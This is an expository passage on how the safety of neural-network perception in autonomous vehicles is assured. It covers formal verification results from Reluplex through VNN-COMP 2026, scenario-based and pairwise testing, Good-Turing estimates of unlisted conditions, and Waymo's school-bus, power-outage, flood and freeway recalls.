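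The best current verifiers work in much this way, with tighter bounds than plain intervals. They compute bounds, split wherever the bounds are too loose, and repeat. Splitting on the state of each unit can produce 2ⁿ cases for n units. A verifier can also split the input region. In this example, halving both inputs gives four boxes, and plain intervals prove y ≤ 1 in each. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 boxes. For the 150,528 colour values of a modest camera image, the number of boxes has more than 45,000 digits.

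Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns any puzzle of a standard type, called 3-SAT, into a ReLU network. The puzzle asks for values of yes-or-no variables that make every clause in a list true, where a clause is true if at least one of its three entries is. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, each 0 or 1, becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

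which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that dealt quickly with every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can. This is a result about the worst case, so it leaves open how hard the networks are that engineers actually build.

### ACAS Xu: five numbers in, one of five advisories out

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the advisories in advance and stored them in a table of more than two gigabytes, large enough to be a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement, which together need less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two further quantities,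 the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks runs. Each network has 300 ReLU units and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (do nothing) and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

This is close to an ideal case for proof, because every input is a physical quantity. "The intruder is distant and much slower" can be written as three inequalities: a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second, and an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second. Other equipment has already detected the intruder and measured its position, so nobody has to define what an intruder looks like.

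Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with their solver, Reluplex. Seven of them, in condensed wording, came out as follows:

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proof for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proof for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
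| Intruder directly ahead (two properties): never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proof for all | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proof | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

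The solver also proved the remaining three, each for a single network, in between 6 and 50 hours.

With 300 units, blind splitting could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex postpones splitting for as long as possible and needed about 1.5 million splits for the 41 proofs in the top row. That is a large number for networks this small, but far below the worst case.

A solver can determine whether a formula holds, but a person still has to judge whether the formula expresses the right requirement. The 35 counterexamples in the second row were acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The one in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the table it was meant to replace. There had already been signs of it in simulations, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

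### From correct advice to no collision

None of these properties rules out a collision. Even if the network is proved to order a turn whenever an intruder is dead ahead, the turn may not be sharp enough, or the network may change its advice two seconds later. Checking for these failures requires closed-loop verification, in which the analysis includes how the aircraft move and runs the network repeatedly.

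Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every state that counts as a near collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation left. For each, they computed which states one second earlier could have led to it, and ran the network to check whether it would have given the necessary advisory. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the chain reached a legitimate starting point, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid.

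Bak and Tran modeled an easy version of the task, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even so, the proof failed, and they refined the grid until they found cases in which the aircraft also collides under the original system, which does not round its inputs. They could guarantee safety only under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed, and only for the version with rounded inputs.

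Even under these generous assumptions, a collision reveals a safety problem, because real intruders sometimes fly straight, whatever else the model leaves out. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would have been much weaker evidence, because real intruders also turn and real sensors are noisy. The networks were an early prototype, so the finding doesn't carry over to the collision-avoidance system itself. It does show that a network can satisfy a set of sensible-looking properties and still allow crashes, even in a model with only two aircraft and five numbers.

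### One image and its near neighbours

For a camera, the inputs are pixel values, and the property that researchers usually prove is local robustness. They take one image x and a tolerance ε and require that

for every x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ ε in every pixel value: label(x′) = label(x)

A common tolerance is 1/255, which lets each colour value change by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Proof time can grow quickly with the size of the region. When Katz and colleagues tried the same kind of property on an ACAS Xu network, the proof around one input took 6 seconds for a tolerance of 0.01 and 4 hours for 0.1.

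Local robustness is useful, but it falls far short of showing that "the detector finds people in fog". In an invented example, a person's dark coat has a pixel value of 40 and the wall behind it 120. Fog replaces half of the light from each with its own pale grey, say 200, which raises the coat to 120 and the wall to 160. The coat has changed by 80 steps, so a proof for changes of one step does not cover the foggy image.

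Raising the tolerance to 80 doesn't help. The region would then include the foggy image, but also an image in which coat and wall are both at 80 and the person has vanished. A detector that still reported a person there would presumably have to report one in front of every blank wall. The region includes every change up to the tolerance, whereas fog is a particular pattern of large changes. A detector should withstand that pattern, but not every other change of the same size.

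A local proof also covers only one image and its close neighbours, showing one person in one pose at one distance, so the next frame needs another proof. It establishes only that the network's output stays the same across those images. If the network fails to detect the person in the original image, the solver can prove that it fails to detect them in all the neighbouring images too.

### What verifiers managed in 2026

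Researchers compare their verifiers every year in a competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. A selection:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Values in the input | Property | Time limit per case | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten properties of 2017 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
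| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (somewhat larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Local robustness | 100 seconds | 178 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness, ε = 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200, with one disputed higher claim |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Local robustness | 480 seconds | 36 of 45, all of them counterexamples |
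| VGG-16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | Local robustness, for changes to between one value and all | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu row allows a direct comparison with 2017. Three verifiers settled all 186 cases in under two minutes each, often in a few seconds, including the strong-turn property that Reluplex could not settle. Part of the gain comes from running on graphics processors, but much of it comes from better bounds and choices of where to split. Vibecheck, the runner-up overall, was built in two months with an AI coding assistant, so the field may well keep advancing quickly.

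The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Verifiers handled all 18 cases for a network of 138 million parameters but stalled on transformers of 76,000, whose internal operations are harder to bound. The percentages are hard to compare across rows because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets exclude cases that a simple method could already prove. Verifiers proved none of the traffic-sign cases, and every one they settled was a failure of the network.

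One benchmark is the closest to the warehouse vehicle because it uses an object detector, a cut-down version of YOLO. The detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a vehicle's camera delivers images with hundreds of times as many. The property requires that the detector still locates the object with at least one box after a small disturbance. The best verifier settled 66 of 72 cases.

Some of these proofs may be wrong. Eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a counterexample, though the winner did so only once. A false proof is detected only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. The verifier ACT claimed to have solved all 200 transformer cases, against 123 for the next best. The proposers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, so little could have exposed a mistake, and ACT's result is best treated as unconfirmed.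 Rounding adds to the doubt, since Reluplex and most of its successors compute with finite precision. Katz and colleagues conceded that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee a sound result. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that others can check.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. In the competition's models for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained for a tolerance of 2/255 labels 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier can certify 66% as both correct and robust. For a tolerance of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the network labels 57% correctly and a verifier can certify 35%. Ordinary training does far better than 57% on these images. A person detector that lost that much accuracy would be more dangerous to the people in front of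 it, even though it would be easier to verify.

### The missing formula

Computation is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, though unevenly. Faster solvers do not reduce a second obstacle. To prove that the detector reports every person within eight metres, engineers need a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the image shows such a person. That formula would itself be a perfect person detector, so the vehicle could use it instead of the network.

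Nobody has a formula for which images show a pedestrian, for the same reasons that "pedestrian" is hard to define in general. ACAS Xu doesn't need one because its inputs are already distances and angles, although the difficulty remains for the equipment that produces them. Local robustness proofs don't need one because they start from an image a human has labelled and consider only changes too small to affect what the label should be. Rueß and Burton similarly separate safety problems that come from the difficulty of the task from those that come from a particular learning technique. By that distinction, the lack of a formula comes from the task, whereas slow solving comes from the technique.

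Some researchers have tried to make the input region represent physical changes. One of the competition's benchmarks, MetaRoom, replaces arbitrary pixel changes with those that result from moving the camera inside a scanned room. The best verifiers settled 99 of its 100 cases. However, the camera movements are tiny. Examples are a rotation of 0.00025 degrees and a shift of 0.01 mm, which a vehicle at walking pace covers in about seven microseconds.

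### Letting another network draw the images

Recognising a person in an image is hard to write down, but drawing a person at a known place is easier. This suggests turning the problem round. Let g be an image generator that takes a scene s (who stands where) and some settings z (lighting, texture and so on) and produces the camera image. The property then becomes:

for every s in S and z in Z: the network's output on g(s, z) is right for s

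The solver now searches over scenes and settings, which may be only a few numbers, and s gives the correct answer, so no one has to define it in pixels.

The best-known example is TaxiNet, a network used to steer an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Researchers trained an image generator on this kind of scene and joined it to the steering network. The joint network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that stand for everything else that changes in the picture. This reduces the camera problem to about the size of ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues include a version in which the verifier must show, region by region, that the steering output stays within a set margin of a simple linear formula. If it does, engineers can analyse the aircraft's path along the taxiway using the formula in place of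 the network. Nine verifiers settled all 60 cases, and the property held in 59.

The computation is therefore manageable, but the proof covers only the images that the generator can draw. If the generator never learned to draw a fuel truck, wet tarmac with reflections or a person on the centre line, the proof does not cover them. Extending the result to the real taxiway would require showing that every image the camera will ever take is close enough to one of the generator's images, and that the steering network tolerates the difference. Solvers handle this kind of tolerance question, although they would again have to treat every pixel as an input. They cannot establish that the images are close enough, because that is a claim about the world for which the only evidence is more images.

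In another of the competition's benchmarks, a generator network draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. In 12 of 21 cases, the verifiers found settings for which the estimate falls outside the permitted range. It is unclear which network caused the error. The estimator may have misjudged the distance in a good picture, in which case the perception is unsafe, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place, in which case the test was faulty.

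### Whether a proof about a world model is worth having

An image generator is one piece of a world model, a model that predicts how the world will respond to a system's actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper, makes the most ambitious case for proofs of this general kind. It defines a family of approaches that aim at safety guarantees for AI systems and argues that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate those guarantees. It presents this as feasible and compatible with staying competitive. A guarantee about physical harm needs a description of how the world responds, a statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a way to check that the system's actions lead only to those outcomes.

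A proof that no harm occurs in a world model carries over to the street only if the model leaves out nothing that could cause harm, and the solver cannot check that. Even for ACAS Xu, where the equations of motion are old and well tested, Bak and Tran had to assume that there was no noise or delay and that intruders did not turn. No comparable equations exist for what a child with a ball will do on a city street.

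Learning the model from data is the natural response, but it creates new problems. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors in perception, memory, predicted motion or planning can each lead to unsafe decisions. For example, a model that is right about 99.9% of street scenes may be wrong about the ones where someone gets hurt.

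Cause and effect are a particular weak point. Suppose the warehouse logs show that workers cross the aisle only when the vehicle is standing still. The workers may wait for it to stop, or it may stop because it detects them coming. Both explanations fit the logs, but they lead to opposite predictions for a new controller that stops less readily. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, argue that a useful world model must capture the interactions that produce events as well as generate plausible observations. They relate this to research on identifiability, which studies when data suffice to recover the parts of such a model and which alternatives cannot be distinguished from the data. More logs of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. An experiment with the vehicle might, but a safety officer would probably approve it only if a dummy took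 the worker's place.

Defenders of the approach can reasonably reply that every safety argument rests on some model of the world, including the one in a test engineer's head, and that a written model at least exposes its assumptions to criticism. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes roughly this argument. It treats safety conclusions as conditional on assumptions about motion, state estimation, uncertainty bounds and operating conditions, and proposes that the system check during operation whether current evidence supports them. If it doesn't, the system should gather more information, hand over control or hold back. This is sensible, but the system can only check assumptions that somebody wrote down.

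A stronger reply is that the model doesn't have to be accurate if it is cautious. Engineers needn't predict what a pedestrian will do if they allow for everything a pedestrian could do. Suppose that people beside the road may step straight towards the vehicle's path at any moment, at up to u = 2 m/s. The vehicle stops short of them if it can and otherwise keeps its speed and is past before they arrive. With the braking delay t, speed v and deceleration b from the stopping-distance formula, its front can never hit anyone who starts at least this far from its path:

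clearance = u · (t + v ÷ (2b))

In the aisle, at 5 km/h with gentle braking, the required clearance is 1.7 metres, which a painted line can maintain. On a dry city street at 50 km/h, it is 3.3 metres. People on a pavement often stand within 1.5 metres of passing cars, and at that distance the formula gives a maximum speed of about 11 km/h. The proof holds whatever the pedestrians intend to do, provided that nobody runs, but the operator did not want a car that has to slow down this much at every bus queue.

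Rueß and Burton express the aim of such proofs for an emergency-braking function EB as EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking that starts in the set S of safe situations must also end in S. In the aisle, engineers can describe S and may be able to prove the inclusion. But the proof assumes that the vehicle has correct information about where the people are. A cautious model of motion accounts for what people might do next, but engineers still need either the missing formula or a different kind of evidence to show that the camera has detected them.

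## Testing by scenario and the conditions nobody listed

Testing is the obvious source of that other evidence. On most days, nobody runs out in front of the shuttle on its route, so recording its ordinary drives would capture few difficult situations. In scenario-based testing, engineers stage these situations, usually in a simulator and sometimes on a closed track, and check whether the vehicle can handle them.

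### From a sentence to a single test

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe four levels of scenario, from a sentence in plain language to a test that a simulator can run. For the shuttle, they might look like this:

| Level | Form | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | Plain language | A child runs out from behind a parked van |
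| Abstract | Machine-readable description | Objects "child", "van" and "shuttle", with the relations "hidden behind" and "crosses the path of" |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Shuttle at 10 to 20 km/h, child at 1 to 4 m/s, child 0 to 2 m in front of the van, daylight to street lamps |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 18 km/h, 2.5 m/s, 0.5 m, dusk |

A pass in the concrete test strictly covers only that child, at that speed, in that light. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) sort concrete scenarios into typical ones, critical ones (which carry a safety risk) and edge cases (which are rare and lie on the boundary of the ODD). The groups overlap, because an ordinary junction can also be dangerous.

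The number of concrete tests grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If a logical scenario has 10 attributes and engineers pick 5 values for each, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. With 20 attributes there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. A simulator that ran one test a second would finish the smaller set in under four months and the larger one in about three million years. In the fenced aisle, where the light and the clothing hardly vary, four attributes with three values each might be enough, for a total of 81 tests.

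Five values per attribute is also coarse. Testers who try 10, 12.5, 15, 17.5 and 20 km/h never try 16. Zhao and colleagues give this arbitrary choice of steps as one reason coverage figures lack credibility.

### Covering pairs instead of everything

Pairwise coverage demands much less. Every value of every attribute has to occur together with every value of every other attribute in at least one test, but larger combinations may go untested. With three attributes of two values each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

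| Test | Light | Road | Clothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Day | Dry | Pale |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Dark |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Dark |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Pale |

The four tests include every pair of the conditions night, wet road and dark clothing, but no test has all three. A detector that misses people only when they wear dark clothes on a wet road at night would pass all four tests.

Pairwise coverage reduces the number of tests far more for larger problems. Ten attributes with five values each have 1,125 pairs of values. One test covers 45 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen tests cover them all. Three-way coverage of the same attributes must include 15,000 combinations, which takes at least 125 tests and usually a few hundred.

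Pairwise coverage works if failures depend on no more than two attributes. That is often a fair assumption for conventional software, where a bug tends to depend on one or two conditions in the code. It is harder to defend for a network that mixes all the pixels of an image, or for a street where several things must coincide to cause a failure. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that is hazardous in a certain place only if other obstacles are also in certain places. A set of 40 pairwise tests can include at most 4,800 of the 15,000 three-way combinations.

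The method also relies on one test to represent each combination of conditions. A detector that misses one person in ten under some combination will still pass that test nine times out of ten.

### What complete coverage leaves open

Zhao and colleagues point out that even if a vehicle passes every test and the tests reach 100% coverage by the chosen criterion, the remaining risk is unknown. Coverage shows which parts of the input space the testers have tested, and there is no direct way to convert that into a probability of failure.

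A safety argument needs the failure probability weighted by the operational profile, as in the contract. Zhao and colleagues call it the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario, or pfs. If the logical scenarios divide up the whole ODD, then

pfs = θ₁·Op₁ + θ₂·Op₂ + … + θₙ·Opₙ

where θᵢ is the probability of failure within logical scenario i and Opᵢ is the share of that scenario in actual operation. A complete set of passed tests gives weak evidence about each θᵢ and none about any Opᵢ.

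Suppose the detector misses one person in ten under one combination of conditions but passes its test there by chance. That combination could add 1 in 100 to the pfs if it makes up a tenth of all encounters, or 1 in a million if it makes up 1 in 100,000, and the test report would be the same either way.

If testers know the shares, they can correct for this by testing hard cases far more often than they occur and weighting each result by how often the case really happens, a technique called importance sampling. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) instead proposes competence tests in situations such as another car cutting in, with test cases packed more closely where the risk is higher. A vehicle that passes them all avoids collisions in a "certified proportion" of situations. Because the method doesn't select cases by how often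 they occur, that proportion is not a crash rate, and the paper doesn't present it as one. The tests are a reasonable way to decide whether a vehicle is fit to take part in traffic at all, but they can't produce a figure to compare with an acceptance criterion.

### When finding more faults helps less

Scenario-based testing might still be the better way to find faults, since it concentrates on difficult situations, but Zhao and colleagues doubt that it always is, because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. They cite E. Adams's analysis of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Repairing a thousand of those prevents as many failures as repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years. A test campaign can therefore repair many faults and leave the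 vehicle about as dangerous as before.

Their comparison is with mile-based testing, in which the vehicle drives real or simulated miles and meets situations as often as they naturally occur. They adapt a model from research on software testing. The vehicle has one fault, which makes it fail in a share q of the scenarios it meets in operation. The testers run t tests, and if any test fails, they repair the fault completely. With mile-based testing, the fault escapes all t tests with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected pfs afterwards is

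q · (1 − q)ᵗ

With scenario-based testing, the testers run tᵢ tests in logical scenario i, each of which reveals the fault with probability dᵢ. The expected pfs is then

q · (1 − d₁)^t₁ · (1 − d₂)^t₂ · … · (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

If tests are equally likely to reveal the fault in every logical scenario, all the dᵢ equal a single value d, and scenario-based testing is better exactly when d is greater than q. Testers pick hard cases to make d large. But if they stage sudden swerves and the fault is a failure to notice people in grey coats, their tests may find it less often than ordinary driving would.

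In their other case, the fault can occur in only one logical scenario. The testers divide their tests equally among all n scenarios, and within the critical one both methods are equally likely to hit the fault. What matters then is whether that scenario makes up less or more than 1/n of real driving. Zhao and colleagues derive this by algebra and give no worked numbers, so the following are invented. There are 100 logical scenarios and 10,000 tests:

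| Critical scenario | Share of operation | Failure rate within it | Fault escapes scenario-based testing | Fault escapes mile-based testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 13% | 82% |
| Common | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 14% |

Scenario-based testing is far better at finding the fault in the rare scenario, because it spends 100 tests there, whereas ordinary driving produces about ten. In the common scenario, ordinary driving produces about 2,000 and wins. (One sentence in the paper gives this second result the wrong way round, but the algebra is clear.)

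So neither method is better in general. The comparison favours mile-based testing in one respect, because it gives both methods the same number of tests even though 10,000 simulated scenarios cost much less than 10,000 encounters on the road. It also assumes that a repair removes the fault completely and adds no new one. That assumption favours both methods, and Waymo's experience, described below, gives reason to doubt it.

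### How closely the simulator matches the road

Most scenario tests take place in simulators, so their results carry over only as far as the simulator behaves like the road. Researchers usually measure this by comparing images or sensor readings. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the risk estimates instead, and call the measure Risk Estimation Fidelity. A simulator achieves it if

Pr( |estimate from simulator − estimate from road| < ε ) > 1 − α

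Here ε is the largest difference that the engineers will tolerate and 1 − α is the confidence they require. In a worked example with made-up data, the failure of interest is a near miss, ε is two percentage points and the required confidence is 95%:

| Data | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is below 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 17 in 500 | 3.4% | – |
| Simulator | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
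| Same simulator, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

More runs reduce the sampling error of the simulator's estimate, but they can't remove a bias in the simulator or the sampling error in the road data, so the engineers in the example eventually have to improve the simulator. They then run 50,000 scenarios in it and count 1,415 near misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3.0% for the near-miss rate.

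That narrow interval describes only the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with any rate between about 2% and 5%, and a tolerance of two percentage points is large compared with a rate of 3%. The measure is also much weaker for rarer events. If one scenario in 100,000 ends in a crash, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain none, and a simulator that never produces a crash would match them perfectly.

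Zhao and colleagues treat a failed comparison as good evidence that something is wrong, but say that a successful one needs support from the quality of the physical models and of the simulator's development. They add that a simulator can match the overall failure rate while producing quite different failures. They also consider missing a real hazard much worse than inventing one, but their measure currently penalises both equally.

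### Encounters of a new kind

The model of Zhao and colleagues assumes that the logical scenarios together cover the whole ODD. If the fault occurs only in a situation that nobody listed, every dᵢ is zero, and the expected pfs remains q regardless of the number of tests. Mile-based testing might still encounter that situation.

Engineers can try to lengthen the list, as Hodge and colleagues do with two language models. One proposes scenarios, the other checks whether they are realistic, and a simulator then runs them. The results guide the next round, which either varies the scenarios that caused trouble or tries new ones. Language models are trained on descriptions of many odd events, so they may well suggest some that the engineers forgot. But their prompts describe the system and its environment as the engineers understand them, and the simulator can run only what somebody has modelled.

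Engineers can use an encounter log to estimate, up to a point, how much is missing from their list of conditions, which they could not learn from the list alone, however long it was. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose the operator has logged 100,000 encounters and sorted them into kinds, such as "adult crossing", "person pushing a bicycle" or "person carrying a mattress", and 50 of these kinds appear exactly once. An encounter picked at random from the log then has a 50 in 100,000 chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new to somebody who had seen only the others. The next encounter should therefore be of a new kind with a probability of about 1 in 2,000.

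The algebra gives the same result. Let pⱼ be the probability that an encounter is of kind j, and N the number of encounters in the log. Kind j is missing from the log with probability (1 − pⱼ)ᴺ, so the expected probability that the next encounter is of a new kind is

sum over all j of pⱼ · (1 − pⱼ)ᴺ

The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once is

sum over all j of N · pⱼ · (1 − pⱼ)ᴺ⁻¹

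Dividing the second sum by N gives almost exactly the first, because the difference between the exponents N and N − 1 has a negligible effect for 100,000 encounters. This works without knowing how many kinds there are or the value of any pⱼ.

The estimate assumes that encounters are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Fifty oddities from one carnival parade would not be independent, and moving to another town would change the distribution. The estimate also depends on how finely the operator sorts encounters into kinds. If coat colour counts, there are more singletons and nearly every encounter looks new. If the sorting software files a person carrying a mattress under "van", a new kind goes uncounted.

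The estimate also doesn't show whether the new kinds are dangerous, but it does roughly limit how much they could add to the detector's failure probability. Even if the detector failed on every one of them, that probability would rise by only about 1 in 2,000. This is half of what the invented criterion of one failure in 1,000 encounters allows, and the operator of a slow vehicle might accept it. A city service that can tolerate far fewer failures would have to show that the detector handles most of the new kinds, but it has no examples of them to test the detector on.

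### Why repairing what turns up may not be enough

Developers commonly test self-driving cars on the road, fix whatever goes wrong and resume testing. Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this process may stall well short of acceptable safety, depending on how the risk is distributed among different kinds of surprise. If a few kinds cause most failures, repairs soon remove most of the risk. If the risk comes from a very large number of kinds, each extremely rare (a "heavy tail"), developers will mostly fix problems that were unlikely to recur.

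Two invented fleets show the difference. Both start with one failure in 1,000 encounters, and both drive until they have had a million encounters:

| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds that cause a failure | 100 | 100,000 |
| Probability of each kind | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Kinds seen in a million encounters | Practically all | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Practically none | About 990 |
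| Share of risk left after repairing every kind seen | Almost 0% | 99% |

The developers of the second fleet have made ten times as many repairs as those of the first but removed only 1% of the risk. The Good-Turing estimate distinguishes the two fleets before anyone makes repairs. In the second fleet, about 990 of the million encounters were failures of a kind seen only once, so the estimated probability that the next encounter will be a failure of a new kind is almost 1 in 1,000, nearly the whole failure rate.

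This makes the heavy tail an empirical question that an operator with a good failure log could investigate. The argument is weakest where it assumes that every kind needs its own repair. A single rule to stop for any obstacle covers mattresses, costumes and fallen ladders, and 100,000 kinds of appearance may have only a few hundred causes. With a learned function, it is hard to predict how many other kinds a repair for one will fix. Koopman concludes that vehicles must also be able to recognise a surprise and stay safe when they meet one.

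### What robotaxis ran into

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, provides the fullest public record of problems that appear only after a lot of driving. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document in which NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around it, passing close to the children who were getting off.

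NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, shows that the software already had features to keep the cars from blocking school buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was in the bus's way and moved off. Waymo rolled the release out widely in mid-September, and the first such event it knows of happened on 22 September. The 100 million miles were little evidence about this fault, because the cars had driven them with earlier software. The release may not explain every case, though, since The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) counts six reported by the city's schools since May.

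Waymo updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, but the problem continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes a car in Austin that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A test of the driving software alone could not have revealed this error. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the update had worked, since most of the incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

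The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 also involved a listed condition, dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes a car asks a human for confirmation first. This had worked in smaller outages, but this one darkened about a third of the city. So many cars asked at once that the answers came late, and cars stood waiting in the road. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the company told a later hearing that about 70 people at a time handle such requests for its whole fleet. Mobile connections had also failed, and there were 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections.

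A simulated car at a simulated dark traffic light would have passed the test. The triggering condition was a property of the whole city and the whole fleet, so an engineer listing the attributes of a single encounter would have nowhere to record it. Koopman, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), concluded that regulators should now require some sort of proof that the cars will handle an earthquake properly. The next such event was a traffic jam over the Fourth of July holiday. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that cars idling in the gridlock ran out of charge and blocked the streets for hours.

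Two other recalls in 2026 concern conditions that any description of an ODD would mention. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down and drove in, so the insufficiency lay in its response to the water rather than in detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo excluded times and places with a high risk of such floods while it worked on a final remedy.

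The other recall followed incidents at freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced countermeasures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The company restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and then resumed freeway driving. In November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, noting that this had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", as quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*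 (2026).

These cases suggest that forgotten categories are only part of the problem. School buses, dark traffic lights, floods and roadworks were all foreseeable, and the trouble came from a software change, an overloaded support team, a wrong answer or an unfamiliar arrangement of cones. The cases also don't fit well with a model in which each repair permanently removes a fault. They can't show how dangerous the cars are, because that would require failure rates, and Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus fault or the November freeway incidents. To return to the freeways, Waymo has to give the department sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations". Deciding how many construction zones that evidence must include is a version of the stopping question, and Zhao and colleagues found no answer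 to it in current scenario-based testing.

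## Estimating failure rates from test and road data

If engineers can draw encounters at random from actual use, they can calculate exactly how many a detector must get through without a failure before they can stop testing and claim that it fails less often than some rate r.

### Three divided by the rate

Suppose the person detector fails in a share r of encounters, and that each encounter is independent of the others. It gets through one encounter with probability 1 − r, and through n in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The engineers want a test that a detector this bad would pass at most 5% of the time:

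(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

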